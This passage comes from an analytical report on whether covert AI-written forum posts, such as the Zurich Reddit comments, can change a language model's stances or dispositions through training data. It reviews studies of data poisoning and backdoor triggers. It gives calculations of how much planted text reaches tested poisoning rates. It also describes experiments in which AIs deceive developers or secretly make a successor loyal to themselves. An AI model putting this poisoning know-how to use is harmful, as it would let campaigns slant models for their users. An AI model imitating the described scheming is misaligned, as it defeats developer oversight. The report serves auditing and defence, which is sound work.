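For an invented trigger phrase, n is close to zero, so p is close to 1 however large the rest of the training set is. For rent control, n is large. With 1,783 planted passages and 10,000 clean ones, p is 57.6%. With a million clean ones, p is 50.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from an even split in a test.

On this argument, the posts should be compared with the amount of text about the same question, and their share of the whole training set is only a stand-in for that. A larger collection dilutes an opinion about rent control only because it usually contains more text about rent control. Brand preferences may be closer to the trigger, since few ordinary pages are likely to rank Citroën against Renault. That would help explain why the count fits those experiments so well.

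The formula leaves out a lot. It implies that one planted document would be enough for a new trigger, but 100 were not enough. It also assumes that a model reproduces the balance of its training data, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors all followed one consistent rule, the models gave the correct solutions between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, close to an even split. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59%. A talking point repeated by many accounts is more like a consistent error than a random one, so training may not filter it out just because it is false. However, the models did favour correct answers over a different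 kind of consistent rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that.

Models can retain most of the facts they have learned when a minority of the statements in later training are false. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took models that had already learned facts such as the capital of France and trained them further on text made up only of true and false versions of those facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer for 5–9% of questions. At 50% false they did so for 27–33%, and at 90% or more for over 55%. A higher share of false statements also meant a larger number of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number. Opinions might be easier to change than well-established facts.

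Models also give some kinds of text more weight than others. According to *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on conflicting information tend to learn the version in newspapers or scientific reports. The paper suggests this is because such texts agree more often with the rest of the training data. If so, a forum comment against rent control would influence a model less than a newspaper article in favour of it. A developer who rewrites comments in the style of Wikipedia may remove that disadvantage, though the paper does not test rewritten comments.

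### The scaling theory

A mathematical theory from September 2026 also separates cases where clean text dilutes planted text from cases where it does not. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study neither backdoors nor stances. They measure how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary, clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1,

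where both models read the same clean text and ε is the poison rate. In their runs, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and random text or French translations as the poison, the damage roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and during training.

If the loss responded smoothly to planted text around a clean optimum, the exponent a would generally equal 2, and halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. To explain them, Halder and colleagues built a simplified statistical model that estimates many separate quantities from examples that each carry information about only one. Rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information, and the model limits how far any one of them can pull an estimate. These extremes are more common when a parameter, q, is lower.

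When clean examples are scarce, a planted example can outweigh the few that inform the same estimate. Lowering the poison rate ε then corrupts fewer estimates, but each corrupted one is still badly wrong. With the best choice of limit, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). When clean examples are plentiful, planted ones shift every estimate slightly, and the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage tenfold when clean data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is plentiful.

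A trigger phrase resembles a quantity with hardly any clean examples, and rent control resembles one with many. This is only an analogy, because the theory doesn't predict which side of a question a model will take. For q below about 1.24, the ordering reverses and plentiful data gives the smaller exponent. Halder and colleagues also rely on several unproven assumptions to connect the simplified model to language models. The theory is a reason not to apply one dilution rule to every kind of planted text, but it can't be used to calculate a safe number of comments.

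### The Zurich comments as a dose

A developer can estimate the share of its training text that comes from a set of comments as

share = N × L × s × r / D,

where N is the number of comments, L their average length in tokens, s the fraction that survives delivery and filtering, r the number of times training repeats them, and D the total number of training tokens, including repeats. For the Zurich experiment N is 1,783. Assume that each comment has 300 tokens, or about 225 words, and that the model trains on 10 trillion tokens. The table compares the result with 0.001%, the lowest rate that anyone seems to have tested for a stance.

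| Assumption | Tokens from the comments | Share of training tokens | Times below 0.001% | Comments needed to reach 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survive, used once | 535,000 | 0.000005% | 190 | 333,000 |
| 5.5% survive, used once | 29,000 | 0.0000003% | 3,400 | 6.1 million |
| All survive, used four times | 2.1 million | 0.00002% | 47 | 83,000 |
| 5.5% survive, used four times | 118,000 | 0.000001% | 850 | 1.5 million |

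The Zurich comments fall far short in every row as a share of training data, but the first row has enough tokens to match some experiments by count. Its 535,000 tokens exceed the 420,000 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. They also slightly exceed the roughly 520,000 planted tokens that moved brand preferences by 11 points in the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained. That model was trained on 52 billion tokens in all, so applying its result to a model trained on 10 trillion assumes that almost 200 times as much clean text makes no difference, which is hard to believe for a question that people argue about all over the web.

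The Zurich comments also did not all argue for the same position. If 20 of them took the same side on one question, they would contain 6,000 tokens on it, which is too little by either measure. The full 535,000 tokens could reinforce only something the comments had in common, such as using an invented life story to win an argument. The rates tested for brand preferences don't show how much text it would take to give a model that kind of habit.

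A larger campaign could reach the tested range. The 13 surviving Zurich accounts together wrote 10 to 15 posts a day, and at that rate 333,000 comments would take 60 to 90 years. All Reddit users combined wrote about that many every hour in 2023. A buyer therefore has more reason to worry about a large network that pushes one claim for months than about a small experiment covering many topics.

Repeating the feed may help less than the table suggests. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix or less, but recalled about 80% of the facts at 40%. At 20%, longer training didn't help, even after the model had seen each biography about 200 times. They attribute this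 to the model's limited capacity, which is used where it reduces the loss most, so a minor part of the mix may get none.

Those thresholds don't carry over to covert comments, because that model was given biographies of 1.28 million unrelated people, while a single claim about rent control takes up little capacity. The longer runs also added web text in proportion to the biographies, so the biographies' share of the mix stayed the same, whereas using a feed four times within a fixed total raises its share. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more when the mix contained only a random subset of the biographies, which made each remaining fact come up more often. By the same reasoning, a model should learn one claim from a thousand comments more easily than a thousand different claims from one comment each.

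The stage of training can change the answer more than anything in the table. In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, the same 535,000 tokens would make up 0.0005%, half the lowest rate tested for stances. If the developer trained on the comments four times, they would make up 0.002%, twice the lowest rate tested. However, the experiments mixed planted text throughout pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether it persists differently after midtraining. A developer who finds covert comments in its data should therefore calculate their share of each stage that used them, and count how much other text on the same question that stage included.

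## Judging whether the posts change a model's stances

A developer could find out whether a set of posts changed a model's stances by training the model twice, once with the posts and once without, and asking both versions the same questions. For a commercial chatbot, the second run would cost about as much as the first, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison for forum posts. The available evidence comes from small models that researchers trained both ways, larger models that they trained further on chosen text, and comparisons between the politics of training data and the answers of the resulting models.

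### Brand preferences in small models

Graf and colleagues trained models with and without planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 of these in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing.

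The test compared how probable a model found two answers that differed only in the brand names. For each answer y to a held-out question x, the team added up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The answer with the higher total counted as the model's preference, and the score was the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the planted brand. Base models trained without planted text scored between 52% and 55%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, averaged over the three brand pairs.

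| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
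| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The largest base model shifted by 11 to 19 points. Using a hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the shift, so most of the effect was already present with the smallest amount.

Post-training then removed most of the shift. Graf and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) with chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%.

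It is hard to tell whether the shift of 2 or 3 points that remains in the largest model after post-training is real. All 15 averages after post-training are positive, which would be unlikely if the planted text had no lasting effect. But the three results for each model size share one clean model as their baseline, so an unusually low baseline would raise all three. The remaining shift also doesn't grow with the dose of planted text, and the scores are reported without error margins.

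The planted text in the table was laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The team also tried two plainer layouts at the 0.1% rate. In the largest model, text marked only as question and answer left a shift of 2.2 points after post-training. Text without any markers moved the base model by 18.2 points, but after post-training the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's. Most forum comments look more like the unmarked text. In the smallest model, however, unmarked text left the largest shift of the three layouts, at 9 points, so its disadvantage appeared only at larger model sizes.

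The planted text was also very repetitive. At 0.001%, the largest model trained on about 520,000 planted tokens. If each of the 40 texts had about 50 tokens, the model trained on each one about 260 times, or about 26,000 times at 0.1%. A licensed feed will rarely contain this much repetition, and deduplication would remove many exact copies. A covert campaign is more likely to make one claim in thousands of wordings, which this experiment did not test.

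### What a brand preference can stand for

The score records only which of two prepared answers the model gives a higher probability, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. The model also doesn't have to write an answer itself. If asked an open question about the two brands, the same model might list the merits of both.

The test questions also resembled the planted ones. They named both brands and asked which was better, and the base models received them in the same format as the planted questions. A stance on rent control has to hold across questions with much less in common, such as whether a city should cap rents, why landlords sell their properties, and how to vote in a local referendum.

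Training data also contains far more human writing about political and moral questions than about brand comparisons, so the shifts in the base models probably overstate how much the same amount of planted text would change a political stance. It is harder to guess whether the result after post-training would overstate or understate the change. Developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides in politics, which could hide a learned stance, but their example answers could also favour one side.

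Brand preference is a much better stand-in for the marketing on r/biohackers, where companies want a chatbot to recommend their peptides. But even for brand preference, the experiment planted no text in the post-training data, where forum posts might have a stronger effect.

### When post-training makes a model more one-sided

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that post-training amplified imbalances of opinion. This seems to contradict the fading that Graf and colleagues observed.

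They took survey questions from the Pew Research Center on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, chose different answers. There were 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each pair of groups, the team built 11 training sets in which the share of answers matching the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters on these sets and calculated

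agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is above 0.7, post-training has amplified the imbalance.

The amplification appeared for all three models and all three pairs of groups, on questions whose paraphrases were in the training set. It remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of counting only each model's top answer. Counting top answers can exaggerate a model's lean, because a model that gives the Democratic answer a 70% chance on every question would always have it as its top answer and score 1. On questions that were not in the training set, the models moved in the same direction by a smaller amount, mostly as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%.

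The two results are compatible because the one-sided text appeared at different stages of training. In the brand experiment, it was in the pretraining data, and the post-training examples promoted neither brand. In the survey experiment, the post-training examples were one-sided. Post-training can weaken or strengthen a preference, depending on whether its own data support that preference.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further post-training could remove a preference, which is closer to what happened in the brand experiment. They first used supervised fine-tuning to give Llama 3.1 8B a preference for one party's answers. A second round on balanced answers removed the preference, however strong it had been. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one, left the preference almost unchanged on balanced data, and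 an extreme preference disappeared only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a method that samples several answers from the model and rewards the better ones, no mixture of answers restored balance.

Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, the method that removed preferences most reliably in these tests. Developers commonly follow it with preference training, which would start from a model whose planted preference had already faded. It therefore seems more likely to preserve what remains of the preference than to restore what was lost. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues created their preferences in post-training and nobody seems to have tested the same sequence on preferences planted in pretraining.

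The survey experiment gives a buyer more reason to worry about forum posts used in post-training than in pretraining. Suppose a post-training set has 100 examples about rent control, 50 on each side. Adding 67 examples against it brings that side to 70%. This is not a measured threshold, but it shows how few posts can unbalance a small set. In pretraining, the same posts would be a tiny share of the data. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed general task data into their training sets, so a large amount of unrelated material does not necessarily protect a model.

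Having the model reason before it answered brought its agreement score close to the mixture in the training data. It no longer exaggerated that mixture, but a model trained on 70% Democratic answers still favoured them.

The agreement score is also a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a stance. Two models can look equally partisan in an ordinary test but react differently when pressed to change their answers. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favouring Democratic answers, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched answers on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 14% for those that had favoured Democratic answers from the first stage.

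Even if developers keep forum posts out of post-training, a model can still pick up preferences from another model's answers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had models with a political, educational or religious preference answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They trained smaller models on 5,000 of the answers at a time, and the smaller models picked up the preferences, even when they belonged to a different model family. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so a preference that came from forum posts could reach a model whose own training data contain none of those posts.

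### Scripted news in Chinese

Commercial models have already trained on large amounts of one-sided text from governments that control their press. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) mainly examines China, where newspapers print articles scripted by the state's propaganda authorities. People wrote these articles, but they resemble covert AI persuasion in that readers cannot see who is really behind them.

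The argument is based on six studies. The first checks whether the text is in open training data, and the second checks whether commercial models have trained on it. The third tests the text's effect by experiment. The fourth and fifth look for a matching pattern in commercial models, and the sixth looks for that pattern in other countries.

In the first study, the team compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection built from Common Crawl, with two sets of state-coordinated text. One set held about 531,000 scripted newspaper articles, and the other held about 199,000 articles from a government-approved study app. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared enough wording with these sets to suggest copying, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match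 rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies and borrowings elsewhere on the web, which a filter that blocked official sites would have missed. Screening for covert persuasion is difficult for the same reason once other users have quoted a post.

In the second study, commercial models received the first half of phrases typical of the state-coordinated text and completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show that the phrases changed any of the models' answers.

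The third study tested the effect directly. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on three different sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news;
- news from state-controlled papers that was not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
- general web pages from which the team had removed documents resembling state-coordinated text.

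Each version then had the same post-training on English example answers. The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This figure is a win rate, so 50% would mean no difference, and it doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became.

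All three training sets raised the win rate, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and some from news about the same subjects. Scripted news had the largest effect, which is the best evidence that the slant of the text mattered. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

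Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them came to no more than 3.3 million tokens, about six times the estimated total for the Zurich comments. But they were the only text in that stage of training, which came after the rest of pretraining. As Waight and colleagues point out, later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. The model had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset them. Scripted articles scattered through a normal pretraining run would probably have much less effect. The experiment is closer to a midtraining stage in which most of the text about a subject comes from one side.

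The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and again found that scripted news made answers more favourable. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. This is consistent with the fading in the brand experiment, and suggests that English-only post-training may leave more of a slant in other languages.

The remaining studies compare commercial models' answers in different languages. In the fourth, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, all translated into one language to hide which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing. The fifth found the same tendency in several models, using questions from real users. The sixth covered 37 countries,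 each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat some of these tests with newer models.

A difference between languages could have other causes. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to China than English ones, even without instruction from the state, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. They also acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. Their evidence makes it likely that large bodies of coordinated text have shifted commercial models' answers, but it isn't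 enough to measure the shift.

They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. The Zurich comments met none of these conditions, since they were few, argued for many different positions, and were in English. A long campaign in a smaller language could meet all three, so the same number of covert posts might affect a model more in a licensed feed from an Estonian forum than in one from Reddit.

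### What a correlation over eight issues can show

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of six open training datasets and compared it with the answers of models trained on those datasets. They did not plant any text in the data.

Language models classified a sample of documents from each dataset. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining and midtraining sets leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets, by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining and midtraining sets, 4.5 in a set of preference data and 6.3 in a set of example answers.

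For eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, the researchers calculated the stance of each dataset as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. To find the models' stances, they used 239 statements from online tools that match European voters to parties. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each, which makes the result much less dependent on one choice of words than a single question would be.

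Across the eight issues, the stances expressed in the data and by the models had an average correlation of r = 0.88, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The table gives the individual results. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers released the data from several stages of its training.

| Model | Training data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
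| OLMo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Each correlation is calculated from eight points, so most of the intervals are wide. The result for Pythia is compatible with no relationship. The five OLMo rows describe one model at successive stages, so they are not independent confirmations.

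Even eight points may overstate the evidence. If a dataset had a stance of +0.6 on four policies that the left tends to support and −0.6 on four that it tends to oppose, a model that leaned only slightly left, at +0.1 and −0.1, would correlate with it perfectly. That correlation would reflect one shared leaning rather than eight separate influences, and it would not measure how strong the leaning is in the model.

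The pretraining and midtraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.92 with the dataset it was trained on, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other dataset at 0.77 or more. A high correlation therefore cannot show which dataset a model learned its stances from. It also would not reveal the effect of a few thousand covert posts, since they would barely change the stance of a dataset containing millions of documents on the same issues.

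Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not proof of cause. They do show that the general political direction was already present in the OLMo base model and survived post-training, whereas the planted brand preferences mostly faded. The findings of Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. OLMo's post-training data leaned in the same direction as its pretraining data, and more strongly, while nothing in the brand experiment's post-training was meant to favour the planted brands.

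### Which planted claims last

People often support or oppose a policy because of what they believe the facts are. A covert campaign against rent control might spread a story that landlords in some city stopped making repairs after the city capped rents. If a model learned the story as fact, its answers about rent control could change even if it was never trained on an explicit argument against the policy.

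Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how thoroughly models adopt false claims in *Believe It or Not*. They took Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, and trained it further on 40,000 AI-written documents that presented one false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims, which ranged from plausible news events to a false law of gravity. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it stood by the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

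Most of the claims passed the first two tests. A model trained to treat 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the usual temperature for baking cakes could use the higher figure when writing oven software. Many models defended the false claims through four rounds of debate with another model. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to how often it accepted the claims.

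Models trained on many kinds of document applied the claim more widely than models trained on rewordings of a single description. The brand experiment repeated the same 40 texts, so it is a poor guide to a campaign that presents one claim in many kinds of post. Such a campaign might have more effect per token than the planted brand text did.

Plausibility mattered too. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity, were fragile, and models often identified them as false when asked to criticise a text containing them. Nothing in a model's original training data contradicted claims about events after that data ended. In the strictest test of internal activity, the researchers could not tell these claims, or three out of five plausible claims about earlier events, from true statements. Covert posts about a new bill, a recent scandal or an obscure product are therefore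 a greater risk than posts on a question debated for decades.

The doses were far larger than anything known from Reddit. One claim accounted for half the documents in its training run, and no post-training followed that might have weakened it. Slocum and colleagues also say they did not test beliefs about what is right or desirable. Their results support the idea that consistent, varied documents can teach a model a false fact that later affects its answers, but they don't show that arguments for a value judgement would work the same way.

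### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that propagandists have already changed chatbots through their training data concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. Few people visit the sites. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested the sites were aimed at AI models rather than human readers.

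In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 responses and debunked them in nearly half. Some prompts asked neutral questions, but others assumed a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, so the overall rate is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would receive a false answer.

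Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. In their smaller audit of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argued that the references came mainly from gaps in coverage, known as data voids. When a user asks about an obscure claim that reliable outlets have ignored, a chatbot's search tool may find little except the pages that promote it.

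The evidence fits that explanation better than it fits training. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the responses linked directly to the network's articles, as one would expect from a chatbot that had just retrieved them. A model that had only learned the claims in training could not reliably supply working links to particular articles. The difference between the two audits also suggests that the choice of questions strongly affects the result.

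However, neither audit rules out an effect on training, because both tested chatbots that could search the web. A claim with little competing coverage would also have an advantage in training, as claims about recent events did in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. An auditor could turn search off, and could also compare models whose training data ended before a claim first appeared with later versions from the same developer.

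## Judging whether the posts change a model's wider dispositions

The Zurich comments were similar in manner but not in opinion, so any general effect on a model would be on a disposition, such as a tendency to argue with users who did not ask for an argument.

This could happen in three ways. A model could learn to persuade from examples of persuasion. It could learn from text about manipulative AIs that AIs manipulate people, and then do so itself when told it is an AI. Or it could pick up some of another AI's traits by training on that AI's writing, whatever the writing is about.

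### Learning to persuade

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on harmless persuasion makes a model persuade people unasked. They used 600 claims in six categories, from benign facts to plainly harmful proposals such as kidnapping. For each claim, a simulated user said they did not believe it. The model had no instruction to persuade, and another model judged whether its first reply tried to convince the user of the claim.

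The training data came from an Anthropic collection of claims paired with arguments, on subjects chosen to be neither polarised nor malicious. The team removed 280 deceptive arguments, which left 1,014, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to each claim with the matching argument. The table shows how often the model tried to persuade the user.

| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
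|---|---|---|
| Benign opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The model's replies also became less balanced. Before training it usually acknowledged several views, and afterwards it often took a side and argued for it.

The increase for conspiracy theories is large, but the increase for plainly harmful claims may be only four replies, if each category held 100 claims. Chang and colleagues trained one model on one dataset. Their score counts only arguments for the claim, so a reply that argued against a conspiracy theory counted as no attempt. The training examples all paired a claim with an argument, so the model may have learned a narrow habit of defending whatever claim comes up.

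Openly malicious training data had a much stronger effect. When the team trained the same model on answers written for an "evil" character, it argued for plainly harmful claims 82% of the time and tried to persuade users of benign facts only 6% of the time, down from 91%. The team also tried steering, which adds a pattern associated with a trait to a model's internal activity while it answers. Steering did not reliably increase persuasion, even when the pattern came from examples of persuasion.

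A model that tries to persuade more often is not necessarily better at it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used the same Anthropic collection to measure how well a model persuades. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse fewer requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had changed readers' minds more than the other. They assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source, and recorded their views on ten political questions before and after.

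The stage that used persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The final stage brought it to 0.185, which was not a significant improvement. Neutral text produced a change of 0.056. The size of the effects depended on participants' initial beliefs. Because the persuasive training included instructions to make text more persuasive, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would begin persuading unasked.

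The final stage resembles training on forum replies ranked by votes or deltas. Its result gives no sign that learning from the ranking adds much to learning from the arguments. However, both stages drew on the same arguments, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove there was none.

Both experiments used prompt-and-answer pairs in which the persuasive text was the assistant's answer. But a model that sees r/changemyview threads in pretraining may learn that people argue there without itself becoming more argumentative as an assistant. No experiment appears to have put persuasive forum text into pretraining and then measured unprompted persuasion. If a developer turns threads into prompt-and-answer pairs, however, with the original post as the prompt and a winning reply as the answer, the result closely resembles the data Chang and colleagues used.

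Even then, the bots would add little to what a model learns from the forum's human members, since everyone's direct replies must challenge the post. The bots made only about 0.2% of the forum's posts. They won deltas about three to six times as often as human commenters, so they might account for 0.4% to 1.3% of a training set containing only replies that won deltas. A developer who wants to avoid an argumentative assistant should therefore first consider whether to use such a forum for example answers at all, and only then consider the bots.

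Life stories raise a similar problem, even when they are true. If a developer uses a real building inspector's reply as an example of what the assistant should write, "I inspected buildings for thirty years" becomes false because the assistant never did. Chang and colleagues removed the deceptive arguments from their data, so their results don't show how training on such answers would affect a model's honesty.

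### Learning what AIs are like

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive models. When a developer later tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the systems described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens.

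For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories about AIs facing high-stakes choices. In one set of these documents the AIs behaved badly, for example by deceiving their developers, and in the other they behaved well. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

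The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. Some models received the documents throughout training, some only in midtraining, and some only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of which came from the synthetic documents.

| Documents added | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched | After post-training, matched | After post-training, unmatched |
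|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad conduct, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad conduct, final stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good conduct, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good conduct, final stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

When the team spread the documents throughout training, bad examples had a much smaller effect than good ones. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, about the rate expected from random guessing, and made no difference on the unmatched questions. Adding the documents late had a larger effect on base models, although it used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the model given bad examples late was also worse than the model without added documents.

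After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout training chose the bad action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model that had received no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But they say they lack a clear explanation for several of their results, and they trained only one model for each condition. It would therefore be rash to conclude that early bad examples protect a model, or that the small increase in the base model would survive another developer's post-training.

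In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. Each comment followed a marker for the assistant and judged what the document said against a written set of values. In models with three billion parameters, comments spread throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points. The same comments added only in midtraining did not improve those choices or change which values the model ranked highest.

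The two teams' results may differ because Tice and colleagues used documents that described AIs making choices much like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues tested with dilemmas that their training comments never targeted. Midtraining may teach a model how to act in familiar situations without changing what it prioritizes in new ones. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, so an auditor can't treat either stage as safe.

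A small amount of text may also lose its effect quickly. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning after training on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and 40% after training on question-and-answer pairs. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Their advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, even though they held about 5 million tokens, nearly ten times the estimated total for the Zurich comments.

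### Posts that hide their AI author

The synthetic documents in these experiments were about AIs or written in the assistant's voice. A covert post is neither, and it presents its author as someone like a retired building inspector or a trauma counsellor. A model that learns from such a post what kind of person behaves this way will learn about inspectors or counsellors, so it is hard to see how undisclosed posts could teach a model what AIs are like.

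Minder and colleagues found some evidence that the effect of training text depends on who is speaking in it. In smaller models, third-person comments left scores on their values test close to those of a model trained without comments. The improvement on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same voice as the comments. Forum posts would rarely meet that condition unless the developer wrote its post-training answers in the same style or took them from the forum.

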